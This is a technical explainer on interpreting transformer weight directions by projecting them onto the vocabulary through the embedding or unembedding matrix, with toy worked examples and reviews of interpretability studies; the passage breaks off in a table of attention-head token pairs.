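# Choosing the map from weight-space directions to vocabulary tokens

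## A weight direction, two token matrices and a general formula for the map

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are tables of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the weights, and the numbers the network computes from an input, to try to work out how it produces its output.

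Researchers can interpret a weight vector that seems to do a single job by scoring every token in the vocabulary for how well it matches the vector, then looking at the top twenty or so. If the top tokens are *frost, ice, snow, freezing*, the vector presumably has something to do with cold. This takes only a matrix multiplication, with no input text and no run of the model. But researchers have to choose among several possible multiplications, each suited to a different question, and the choice can change which tokens rank highest for the same vector.

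### What reads and writes the residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a vector of d numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), which researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far:

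h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Attn and MLP are the two kinds of layer, attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer "reads" from it with one linear map and "writes" back to it with another.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes the inner product of the stream with its input weights (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then sum), adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the function's output and adds them to the stream. So each neuron has a read direction (its input weights) and a write direction (its output weights), both vectors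 of length d. Gated MLP layers, which Llama 3 and many other recent models use, give each neuron two sets of input weights and hence two read directions.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head carries over, and a fourth matrix, W_O, turns the result back into a vector of length d. If the attention pattern is fixed, the rest is linear, and a head that attends fully to a position with stream vector h adds W_O W_V h to the stream at the attending position. The product W_O W_V is the head's output-value matrix. It is a d × d matrix, but its rank is far lower than d because it can't exceed the head's internal width, which is typically only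 64 or 128.

Unlike a neuron, a head does not come with ready-made vectors to look at, and the usual way to get some is the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, … have length one and stand at right angles to one another, the left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … do too, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are never negative. Multiply A by a stream vector h and each piece does the same three things: it takes the inner product of v with h, scales it by s, and outputs that multiple of u. The right singular vectors are therefore read directions and the left ones write directions. A head whose matrix had the single piece v = (1,0), u = (2,1), s = 1 (setting aside the rule that u has length one) would respond to a stream vector (3,−1) by writing 3 × (2,1) = (6,3). Two practical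 warnings apply. Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the SVD does not determine which end of a direction is the positive one. And code that stores vectors as rows works with the transposed matrix, which swaps the roles of left and right.

SVD is well suited to very large, low-rank matrices, which is the motivation given in *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads and MLP layers into orthogonal singular directions to find separate computations within a single head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes the SVD of MLP weight matrices as an alternative to training a second network to explain the first.

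### The two matrices that know about tokens

A direction, whatever its source, is a list of d numbers that have no meaning individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving aside layer normalisation, one could rotate the whole residual space, together with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The rotation would change the coordinates of a write direction but preserve the inner product between any two vectors in the space. Interpreting a direction therefore requires other vectors in the same space whose meaning is already known, and the obvious ones are the token vectors.

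The embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U each have one row of d numbers per token. When a token appears in the input, the residual stream starts as that token's row of W_E. (Some models also add a vector for the position.) At the output, the inner product of a token's row of W_U with the final stream vector is that token's score, or logit, as the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

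Despite the name "unembedding", W_U does not undo W_E, and Elhage and colleagues use a transformer with no layers to explain why we shouldn't expect it to. This transformer embeds the current token and immediately unembeds the result, so it has to predict the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is match how often each token follows each other token, which means the product of the two matrices has to approximate the logarithms of those frequencies. For example, applying W_U to the embedding of "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama", not "Barack". Every deeper transformer has the same direct path from W_E to W_U, alongside all the paths through its layers.

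Tied models use a single matrix to both embed and unembed tokens, while untied models use two. Most of the models examined in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) are tied, including GPT-2, but the 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B versions of Llama 3 are untied. A tied model with no layers must have a symmetric table of next-token scores, so it would score "Barack" after "Obama" as highly as "Obama" after "Barack". In a real tied model, the layers have to break that symmetry.

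In untied models, the two matrices can arrange the vocabulary quite differently. Lee and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair within each model, and correlated the results across models of the same family. For the untied Llama 3 models, the correlations with other models in the family were high when computed from the unembedding rows and low when computed from the embedding rows. They leave the cause open. In such models, the choice between W_E and W_U can change which tokens a direction appears to represent.

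### From reading activations to reading weights

The practice began with activations, the vectors a model computes for a particular text. *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), noted that GPT-2 turns its final stream vector into token scores with a fixed linear map, and that one can apply the same map to the stream partway through the model. He called this the logit lens; in its standard form it applies the model's final normalisation step and then W_U. In the middle layers, the top-scoring tokens were surprisingly often plausible guesses at the next token, which later layers refined. For a text that broke off after "GPT-3, an aut", the model's intermediate guess was "oreceptor" and its final guess was the correct "oregressive".

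One can build a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would return gibberish on it. The post offers two reasons why real models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates takes no extra computation, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions in the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes part of the difficulty in interpreting the lens to representational drift, meaning that the model represents the same feature differently at different layers.

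If multiplying a vector in the stream by W_U gives a meaningful result, the same might be true of a fixed vector that a component adds to the stream, which is stored in its weights. Elhage and colleagues had already given two formulas for neurons. The input weights times the embedding matrix show which tokens excite a neuron, and the unembedding matrix times the output weights gives its effect on the scores. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) credit that work and an earlier study of MLP output weights by Geva's group, and extend the idea to every weight matrix in the model, including those in attention heads. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews and projected only the *changes* in the weights onto the vocabulary. The top tokens were words that people use to praise or criticize films. By February 2023, Elhage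 and colleagues' list of follow-ups to their framework included work on whether the SVD of weight matrices yields interpretable directions.

### One formula for all the maps

These authors write their vectors in different ways. Dar and colleagues use row vectors and a token matrix with one column per token; Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, with one row per token in W_U and one column per token in W_E. A single convention removes the confusion. Let directions be column vectors of length d, and let both token matrices have one row per token, so that a vocabulary of n tokens gives a matrix of n rows and d columns. Then every map from a direction x to token scores has the form

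scores = W M x

where W is one of the two token matrices and M, the middle matrix, has d rows and d columns. The result is a list of n numbers. The score of a single token with row w is wᵀMx, and the ranking of tokens by score is the reading of x under that map.

| Map | W | M |
|---|---|---|
| Transpose reading, output side | W_U | identity |
| Transpose reading, input side | W_E | identity |
| Folded layer norm | W_U or W_E | the norm's learned gains on the diagonal, with its mean subtraction where it has one |
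| Pseudo-inverse reading | W_U or W_E | the inverse of G = WᵀW |
| Jacobian lens | W_U | the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at the direction's own layer |

Layer norm, in the third row, is the normalisation step before each layer and before the unembedding. It rescales the stream vector to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain. The Gram matrix G, in the fourth row, measures how unevenly the token vectors fill the residual space.

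One can group the product WMx in two ways, with the same result. W(Mx) transforms the direction and then compares it with the ordinary token vectors. This is the natural way to think of the Jacobian lens, where M carries the direction forward through the later layers. (WM)x leaves the direction unchanged and transforms the token vectors, which is how people usually think of layer-norm gains. A few refinements change W itself, for example by replacing each row of W_E with the token's effective embedding, which is its vector after the first MLP layer, but the formula keeps the same form.

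It also returns a ranking even when the direction has nothing to do with tokens, and no choice of M removes this weakness. Using principal component analysis on the token vectors of large models, Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings occupy a relatively small fraction of the d dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for layers to pass other information to one another. Under the transpose reading, every token's score for a direction in that free part is close to zero, but sorting the scores still puts some token first.

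### A vocabulary of four tokens

A toy model small enough to check by hand makes the differences between maps concrete. Let d = 2, let the vocabulary have four tokens, and let the model be tied, so that W_E and W_U are the same matrix W, with rows

A = (4, 0), B = (3, 1), C = (0, 1), D = (3, −1).

If the direction is x = (2, 1) and M is the identity, each score is a plain inner product. Token A gets 4×2 + 0×1 = 8, B gets 3×2 + 1×1 = 7, C gets 0×2 + 1×1 = 1, and D gets 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. The reading, from highest score to lowest, is A, B, D, C. Doubling x would double every score without changing the order, so the length of the direction does not matter here.

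The middle matrix M can change which token scores highest. If M triples the second coordinate and leaves the first as it is, then Mx = (2, 3) and the scores become A 8, B 9, C 3 and D 3. B overtakes A although neither the direction nor the tokens have changed. The four token vectors also show the unevenness recorded in G. The squares of their first coordinates add up to 34 and those of their second coordinates to only 3, so the first coordinate accounts for most of the difference between high and low scores in this vocabulary.

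### What one might want to know about a direction

People who print a list of top tokens commonly have one of three questions in mind, and the question determines which of these maps is right.

W_U is the matrix for finding what a write direction makes the model output, because the model uses W_U to turn the residual stream into next-token scores. A component near the end of the network has few layers between it and those scores, but one near the beginning has many, and the Jacobian lens is an attempt to account for them. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that the logit lens examines what a representation contains, while the Jacobian lens estimates what it is disposed to influence.

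*What input excites it?* Here the direction is a read direction, which a component compares with the stream, and tokens enter the stream through W_E. In the toy model, this question and the previous one have the same answer under the transpose reading because there is only one token matrix. In an untied model, the answers can be quite different.

The question *which tokens make it up?* asks for amounts of each token vector that add up to x. In the toy vocabulary, (2, 1) is exactly half of A plus one C. Yet C came last in the reading above, with a score of 1, because an inner product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, and C is short. B minus a quarter of A also gives (2, 1), and with four tokens in two dimensions there are infinitely many other combinations, so the question has a definite answer only with a rule for choosing among them. The pseudo-inverse reading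 chooses the combination whose amounts have the smallest sum of squares.

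## Reading what a component writes with the unembedding matrix

For a write direction u, W_U u is the easiest reading to justify, because it follows steps that the model itself carries out.

### From a write direction to token scores

Suppose a component adds a multiple a of its write direction u to the stream. For a neuron, a is the activation, which changes with the input while u stays fixed. For one singular direction of an attention head, a is s(v·h) times the attention weight, where h is the stream vector at the position the head attends to. Later layers add their own vectors, and the residual connections carry a·u along unchanged, so the stream after the last layer is

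h_final = r + a u

where r is everything the rest of the model contributed. Since W_U is linear, the logits are

W_U h_final = W_U r + a W_U u.

The second term is the component's direct effect on the logits. The final layer norm acts before W_U. Its rescaling cannot reorder the tokens, but its gains can, so they belong in the middle matrix M.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call the entries of W_U u static scores, because they don't depend on the input, and call a the dynamic coefficient. They also show that, because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the component multiplies the unnormalised probability of a token with row w by exp(a w·u). In the toy model, where u = (2, 1) gives A, B, C and D the scores 8, 7, 1 and 5, a component with a = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A against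 C by e^0.7, which is about 2, and the odds of A against B by only e^0.1, about 1.1.

When the coefficient a is negative, the ranking reverses, so the tokens at the bottom of the list can matter as much as those at the top. Negative coefficients are common for singular directions, because v·h can have either sign. Geva and colleagues also found neurons with negative coefficients among the most influential in some GPT-2 layers.

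The formula omits every effect that passes through later layers. A later neuron whose read direction overlaps with u will respond differently because of a·u, and a later attention head can copy a·u to other positions, where it affects the prediction of other tokens. These effects end up in r, so r depends on a. A neuron in the last MLP layer has no such effects, so W_U u describes its full effect on the logits apart from normalisation.

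### Only differences between scores count

Adding the same constant c to every logit does not change the prediction, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^c and the softmax then divides this factor out. If W_U u were 5 for every token in the vocabulary, the component would have no direct effect on the prediction.

For this reason researchers often centre W_U over tokens by subtracting the average row from every row. This subtracts the inner product of u with the average row from every token's score, so the ranking stays the same. In the toy model, the average row is (2.5, 0.25), and its inner product with (2, 1) is 5.25. The centred scores are 2.75 for A, 1.75 for B, −0.25 for D and −4.25 for C, in the same order as before.

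Centring does change the signs of the scores, which are easy to misread. A positive score raises a token's probability only if it exceeds the average score, with each token weighted by its current probability. Geva and colleagues state the claim without this condition. Token D has a raw score of 5, but if all four tokens are equally likely at first, adding 0.1u lowers D's probability from 25% to about 23.6%. D's centred score of −0.25 has the right sign here, but in general the centred score is only a guide, because it counts every token equally.

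### Why the token matrix has to be W_U

In an untied model, W_E only supplies the residual stream's initial vectors, so multiplying a written vector u by W_E does not correspond to anything the model does.

If the toy model keeps its four rows as the unembedding matrix W_U but has a separate embedding matrix W_E with rows A = (0, 4), B = (1, 0), C = (3, 0) and D = (0, −1), the direction (2, 1) scores 4, 2, 6 and −1 under W_E, so C is first in the list. But C has the lowest score under W_U, so a component that writes this direction makes C less likely relative to every other token, and someone reading the W_E list would conclude the opposite.

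The W_E list still shows that u points partly the same way as C's starting vector, so a later component that responds to C in the input may also respond to u. This is a hypothesis about later layers and needs a separate test.

The mistake is easy to make because the early work used tied models such as GPT-2. Geva and colleagues call the matrix E, the embedding matrix, which is correct for the models they studied. Code that uses the embedding matrix for an untied model such as Llama 3 8B will list the wrong tokens.

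### The first readings of MLP output weights

Geva and colleagues tested whether the output weights of neurons, which they call value vectors, stand for recognisable concepts. They used GPT-2 with 12 layers and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and ranked the vocabulary by static score for each neuron. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns covering at least four of the top 30 tokens and labelled each pattern as semantic, syntactic or, for WikiLM, a group of names. One GPT-2 neuron had *drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi* near the top, and another had *which, whose, whom, where, who*.

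The headline numbers are shares of tokens, not of neurons. The comparison vectors came from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real weights.

| Share of top-30 tokens that fit a concept | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer on an input | 46% | 39.4% |
| Same, without patterns of stop words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

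Removing stop-word patterns hardly affects single neurons (36.7% in GPT-2), but the sum of all neurons' contributions loses most of its apparent meaning. Geva and colleagues take this as a reason to read neurons one at a time.

In the random row, annotators found patterns even in noise, at nearly half the rate for real GPT-2 neurons. They found far fewer semantic patterns there, marking 4% of the tokens as semantic for random GPT-2 vectors, against 24.9% for real ones. Across layers, the share of tokens that fit a concept ranged from 40% to 70% in WikiLM and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2, so the worst GPT-2 layer was not far above noise. Geva and colleagues argue that their figures are underestimates, since annotators needed 8.5 minutes per vector and must have missed patterns that call for specialist knowledge. They may well be right, but a more persistent annotator would presumably find more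 patterns in the random lists too. When they passed each GPT-2 vector through a layer norm first, the resulting top-30 lists overlapped with the originals by 64.5% on average.

A neuron's list can look meaningful to people without describing what the neuron does. In an experiment that bears on this, Geva and colleagues searched the lists of a 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten neurons, and held their activations at 3, a high value, while the model continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. Using ten neurons drawn at random from those whose lists an automatic toxicity filter rated as harmless reduced it to 52.7%, so the specific content of the lists mattered. Holding the chosen neurons at 3 also made the model less fluent, raising perplexity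 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 21.7 to 25.3. The chosen neurons all came from layer 14 or later, where the direct path accounts for more of a neuron's effect, so the experiment is not evidence for reading early layers this way.

### Singular vectors instead of neurons

Many neurons give muddled token lists, possibly because one neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits Millidge and Black (2022) with reading the singular vectors of attention heads' output-value matrices through the unembedding matrix. They did the same with the input and output weights of MLP layers, mostly in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers.

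The token lists for some late heads had very clear themes. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for frost and cold, water and rain, and dogs and other animals. The first singular vector was usually an exception, with only very common or very rare tokens in its list. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, Millidge and Black read both ends and often found a theme at each. They found nothing recognisable in the singular vectors of random matrices. This is a clearer result than Geva and colleagues got with random vectors, but here nobody annotated the random lists under a fixed protocol.

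They judged interpretability in two ways. First, they inspected by hand 40 singular vectors of each MLP layer's input weights, 960 in all, and accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme. They rejected directions that mixed several themes. The accepted share rose almost steadily with depth, and they describe most directions as uninterpretable by about layer 5, counting down from the top. These are directions the layers read from, so the count is only weak evidence about what the layers write.

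The second method covered output weights as well. GPT-3 proposed a theme for each of the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in the small, medium and large GPT-2 models, and was then prompted to check its proposal. By this measure, about 40 to 50% of directions in early layers were interpretable and 80 to 90% in late ones. The exception was GPT-2 medium's output weights, where the share peaked in the middle layers and then declined, which Millidge and Black could not explain. They also warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists and that the checking prompt only partly corrected this. When judged by hand, singular vectors in the middle of the ranking were clearest, but GPT-3 found no such pattern. I trust the rise with depth, which both methods show, more than any particular percentage.

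Millidge and Black checked their readings against the model's behaviour by deleting singular directions. Subtracting s u vᵀ from a weight matrix deletes one singular direction and leaves the others unchanged. They deleted the direction whose top tokens were words for fire from the layer-22 head and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other directions of the same head, and it rose when they deleted the direction for ice. But deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attributed to many layers doing similar work. The head was also two layers from the end, where one would expect the direct path to the output to dominate.

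The decomposition itself can also make SVD readings hard to interpret. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions gives an equally valid decomposition, and if they are close, a small change in the weights can mix the directions. A muddled token list may therefore be a blend of two lists that would be clear on their own.

Later work relies less on top-token lists. *Beyond Components* tested singular directions on three standard tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. It reports that a "name mover" head, which earlier work had treated as having one function, combines several functions along different singular directions, though some directions remain hard to interpret. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* pairs each direction an MLP layer detects with the direction it writes in response, and measures how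 much each pair contributes directly to the prediction. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In that paper, the left singular vectors are the read directions, the reverse of this report's convention.

### Directions that W_U barely reads

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD to the unembedding matrix W_U itself. Each right singular vector v is a direction in the residual space, and W_U v is a list of token scores whose norm is the singular value σ. The paper prints the top tokens for the directions with the largest σ. When σ is small, a component that writes along v hardly changes any logit, so its list of top tokens means little.

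In the toy model, the singular directions are the two coordinate axes, with singular values of about 5.8 and 1.7. The direction with the smaller singular value, (0, 1), gives A, B, C and D the scores 0, 1, 1 and −1.

Large models have far weaker directions than this, and some components seem specialized to write to them. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of W_U in GPT-2 Small drop to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. Some neurons in the last layer write almost entirely to the directions after this drop. Their output weights are unusually large, even though weight decay should have shrunk them if they did nothing.

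Stolfo and colleagues suspected that "entropy neurons" act through the final normalisation. Such a neuron adds length to the stream in a direction that W_U maps to roughly zero. The normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor. If two tokens have logits 4 and 2, the first is e², or 7.4, times as likely as the second, and halving both logits cuts this to 2.7. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. To test this, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor frozen. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

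One of the six neurons is active when GPT-2 Small repeats a passage it has already seen, and holding it at its earlier average cut the entropy (the uncertainty) of the predictions by up to 70%. None of this could be guessed from a list of top tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models including Pythia, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports the same mechanism for some of the features found in this subspace by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into parts. Other features there had a negligible effect on entropy, so being in the weak subspace does not by itself show that a direction matters.

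Such a direction can act through attention as well as through normalisation. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied LLaMA2 models and called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP at layer 3 adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector at the first token. An attention head must distribute its full attention even when its function does not apply, and this vector marks the first token as a place to put it, known as an attention sink. Because the vector is dark, what the head copies from that token barely changes the next-token scores. When Cancedda removed the dark part of this MLP's output, the loss stayed poor no matter how many of the other directions he kept.

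He concluded that attention sinks are the main function of the dark subspace, partly because swapping dark components between texts, which leaves the first token intact, did little harm. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, used a similar swap and also saw little damage to ordinary prediction in most layers, but they found that it could severely damage copying. Qwen3-8B normally continues a repeated string of random tokens almost perfectly, but swapping the dark parts in early and middle layers cut its copying accuracy by up to 95%. Swapping a control subspace that did equal damage to ordinary prediction left copying largely intact. When a passage contradicted a known fact, the same model favoured the passage's answer in 88% of cases, and in 22% after they shuffled the dark components between positions. Its answers to factual questions without a passage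 hardly changed. The effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were much milder. Entropy neurons also seem to affect copying from context. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them changes whether a model answers from the context or from memory more than ablating random neurons does.

In the cases so far, these directions mattered through indirect routes, so W_U u could still describe the direct effect correctly, if uninformatively. *HARP* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, treats the information lost by dropping the smallest 5% of W_U's singular values as safe to ignore. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives reason to doubt this. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu replaced the part of the final stream vector that lies in the bottom 5% of directions with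 its average, and compared this with changes of equal length in random subspaces. Replacing the bottom part changed the logits less than the random changes did, as expected, but changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average. This happened even with the normalisation's divisor held fixed, so the mechanism of the entropy neurons cannot explain it.

The toy model shows how this can happen. Tokens B = (3, 1) and D = (3, −1) differ only in their second coordinate, so the weak direction (0, 1) alone decides between them. In a real vocabulary, the few tokens that are plausible in a given context may be near-synonyms with almost identical rows of W_U, and Xu found that the bottom directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. The effect varied considerably between documents. The total change in prediction was larger than for random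 directions in only 47 to 68% of them, and a tenth of them accounted for most of the excess loss. For a write direction that lies mostly in the bottom directions, the top of the list over the whole vocabulary is therefore the wrong thing to look at, but the difference between its scores for two tokens that compete in some context can still be informative, even when both scores are tiny.

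## Reading what a component responds to with the embedding matrix

A component with read direction v takes the inner product of v with what the stream already contains. Tokens enter the stream through W_E, so the basic reading of v is W_E v.

### From a read direction to the tokens that excite it

Take a neuron with input weights v and added constant b. At a position whose token has the embedding row e, the stream that reaches the neuron is h = e + r, where r is everything that earlier layers have added (plus the position vector, in models that have one). Before applying its nonlinear function, the neuron computes

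v·h + b = v·e + v·r + b.

The term v·e is the token's entry in W_E v, so the list ranks tokens by how much their own embeddings add to the neuron's input. The layer norm before the neuron also acts on h, so its gains belong in the middle matrix M.

Dar and colleagues describe a neuron's input weights as a detector. If the stream is a sum of concept vectors, the neuron activates when the sum includes the concept its weights match, and the inner products of those weights with all the token embeddings show which tokens activate it. Their derivation led to the pseudo-inverse, so they use this argument to explain why reading with the transpose works in practice.

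On the output side, only differences between scores mattered. On the input side, the scores themselves also matter, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero unless v·h + b is positive. In the untied version of the toy model, (2, 1) scored 4, 2, 6 and −1 for A, B, C and D under W_E. If (2, 1) is a neuron's read direction v, b = −5, and earlier layers have added nothing, only C makes the neuron fire. If b = −10, no token does, and even C needs a contribution of more than 4 from earlier layers. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a token can top the list and still leave the neuron far from firing.

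A neuron in a gated MLP layer has two sets of input weights, so interpreting what it responds to takes two token lists, one for each set. The neuron applies a nonlinear function to the input's inner product with the first set, which acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the input's inner product with the second. A token can open the gate but have a negative inner product with the second set, and the neuron then writes its output direction with the sign reversed.

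### Why the token matrix has to be W_E, and what W_U would mean

In the untied toy model, C ranks last in W_U v for this same v, although C excites the detector most when it appears in the text. The W_U list is still meaningful. Adding a positive multiple of a token's unembedding row to the stream raises that token's logit, so earlier layers can encode a prediction by writing that row. If they write c times the row w, the detector's input rises by c(w·v), and w·v is the token's entry in W_U v. W_U v therefore ranks tokens by how strongly the detector would respond if earlier layers had already written a prediction of them to the stream. This may well be the more useful list for a component near the end of the network, but this reading relies on the extra assumption that earlier layers represent "the next token is probably A" by moving the stream along A's row.

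*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies an attention head that needs both the embedding and unembedding matrices, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a second "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the "love" already in the text and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war". The query reads a prediction, so the paper uses W_U for it. The key reads a token present in the text, so the paper uses embeddings for it, after passing them through the first MLP layer. In the resulting table of scores between predicted and present tokens, 95.72% of tokens had the highest score in their row when matched with themselves. The self-match was much weaker with processed embeddings on both sides, so the head does more than look for two copies of the same token.

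They also tested the assumption behind W_U. When they kept only the component of the head's query input along the relevant unembedding row, attention to the key tokens fell considerably in many cases. In a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, the component orthogonal to that row mattered slightly more than the one along it, and they don't know what it represents. So the W_U reading identified what the head attends to but didn't account for all of the signal it uses.

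GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this choice of matrix made no numerical difference on the query side. It would make a difference in the Llama 3 models, which are untied. Their embedding matrices are arranged quite differently from one model to the next, but Lee and colleagues found that their local structure is similar. They approximated each token's row as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, and for most tokens the weights were nearly the same across the family. A W_E list in an untied model can therefore show a coherent theme even if it has little in common with the W_U list for the same direction.

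### Whether a neuron detects what it promotes

A neuron's input and output weights can both be read as tokens, and in a tied model both readings use the same matrix. Dar and colleagues compared the top 100 tokens for the input weights and the output weights of neurons in GPT-2 medium. In about 5% of neurons, the two lists shared at least 15 tokens, whereas two lists of 100 drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.2 on average. The matching neurons have clear themes, such as months of the year (layer 21), responsibility and supervision (layer 17), and hands, fingers and paws (layer 23).

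Random lists are too easy a comparison, however, because some tokens rank highly for many directions. Dar and colleagues ran a stricter control for a different measure, the average overlap of the two lists in each layer. True pairs overlapped much more than pairs shuffled within the same layer, and the same held for the paired columns and rows of attention heads' weight matrices. This shows that the two ends of a neuron are related on average. The control didn't measure how many shuffled pairs would pass the 15-token mark, so the 5% figure has no direct baseline.

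The low share is not evidence against the readings, because a neuron can usefully respond to one set of tokens and promote another, as when it fires on "Barack" and promotes "Obama". When the two lists match, the neuron reinforces a theme already present in the residual stream. In an untied model, the comparison would need W_E for the input weights and W_U for the output weights.

Dar and colleagues also ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and picked out the most active weight vectors at each layer, including input weights. The top tokens of these vectors covered more of the top tokens of the current stream vector than of a randomly drawn stream vector. This is weaker support than it looks, because a neuron is active when its input weights have a large inner product with the stream, so the two vectors would tend to rank tokens similarly whatever the tokens meant.

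### Token-by-token tables for attention heads

A head's value and key matrices read from the position it attends to, and its query matrix reads from the attending position. Dar and colleagues interpret the rows of these matrices as read directions (64 per matrix in a GPT-2 medium head). In their fine-tuning test on film reviews, the readable changes were in these matrices and the neurons' input weights, not in the weights that write to the residual stream.

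The token list for a single row of W_V depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Nothing nonlinear happens between W_V and W_O, so rotating the head's internal coordinates and undoing the rotation in W_O changes the rows of W_V, and therefore their token lists, but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Neurons don't have this problem, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

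Elhage and colleagues' framework avoids it by multiplying the matrices together. Write W_OV for a head's output-value matrix W_O W_V. If the head attends fully to a position that holds only a token's embedding e, the token with unembedding row w gains wᵀ W_OV e in its score. Doing this for every pair of tokens gives the table

W_U W_OV W_Eᵀ,

with one row per output token and one column per attended token. For attention itself, the match between an attending token with embedding e₁ and an attended token with embedding e₂ is e₁ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e₂, up to a constant scale. With W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K, the full table is

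W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ.

Both sides use W_E here because both positions hold tokens from the text. The attention softmax compares the scores that one attending position gives to the others, so only comparisons within a row matter.

For GPT-2 each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the head's internal width limits how much they can vary independently. Putting the singular value decomposition of W_OV into the first table gives

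W_U W_OV W_Eᵀ = s₁(W_U u₁)(W_E v₁)ᵀ + s₂(W_U u₂)(W_E v₂)ᵀ + …

Each singular direction therefore contributes its output reading multiplied by its input reading. The arbitrary sign of a singular vector cancels out because u and v flip together. For example, suppose a head in the untied toy model has the single piece v = (1, 0), u = (2, 1) and s = 1. Its input reading W_E v is the first coordinate of each embedding row, which gives 0, 1, 3 and 0 for A, B, C and D. Its output reading W_U u is 8, 7, 1 and 5 for the same tokens. When the head attends to C, it adds 24, 21, 3 and 15 to the scores of A, B, C and D. It adds a third as much when it attends to B, and nothing when it attends to A or D.

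Dar and colleagues computed such tables for the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium and listed the 50 highest-scoring pairs for some of them. Because the model's embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, they used one matrix throughout.

| Head in GPT-2 medium | Table | Some of the top pairs | Apparent theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 7 | output-value | Ram / Ramos, Hug / Hughes, Marsh / Marshall | fragments and full names |
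| Layer 19, head 13 | output-value | R / senal, G / vernment, W / nesday | first letter and last piece of a word |
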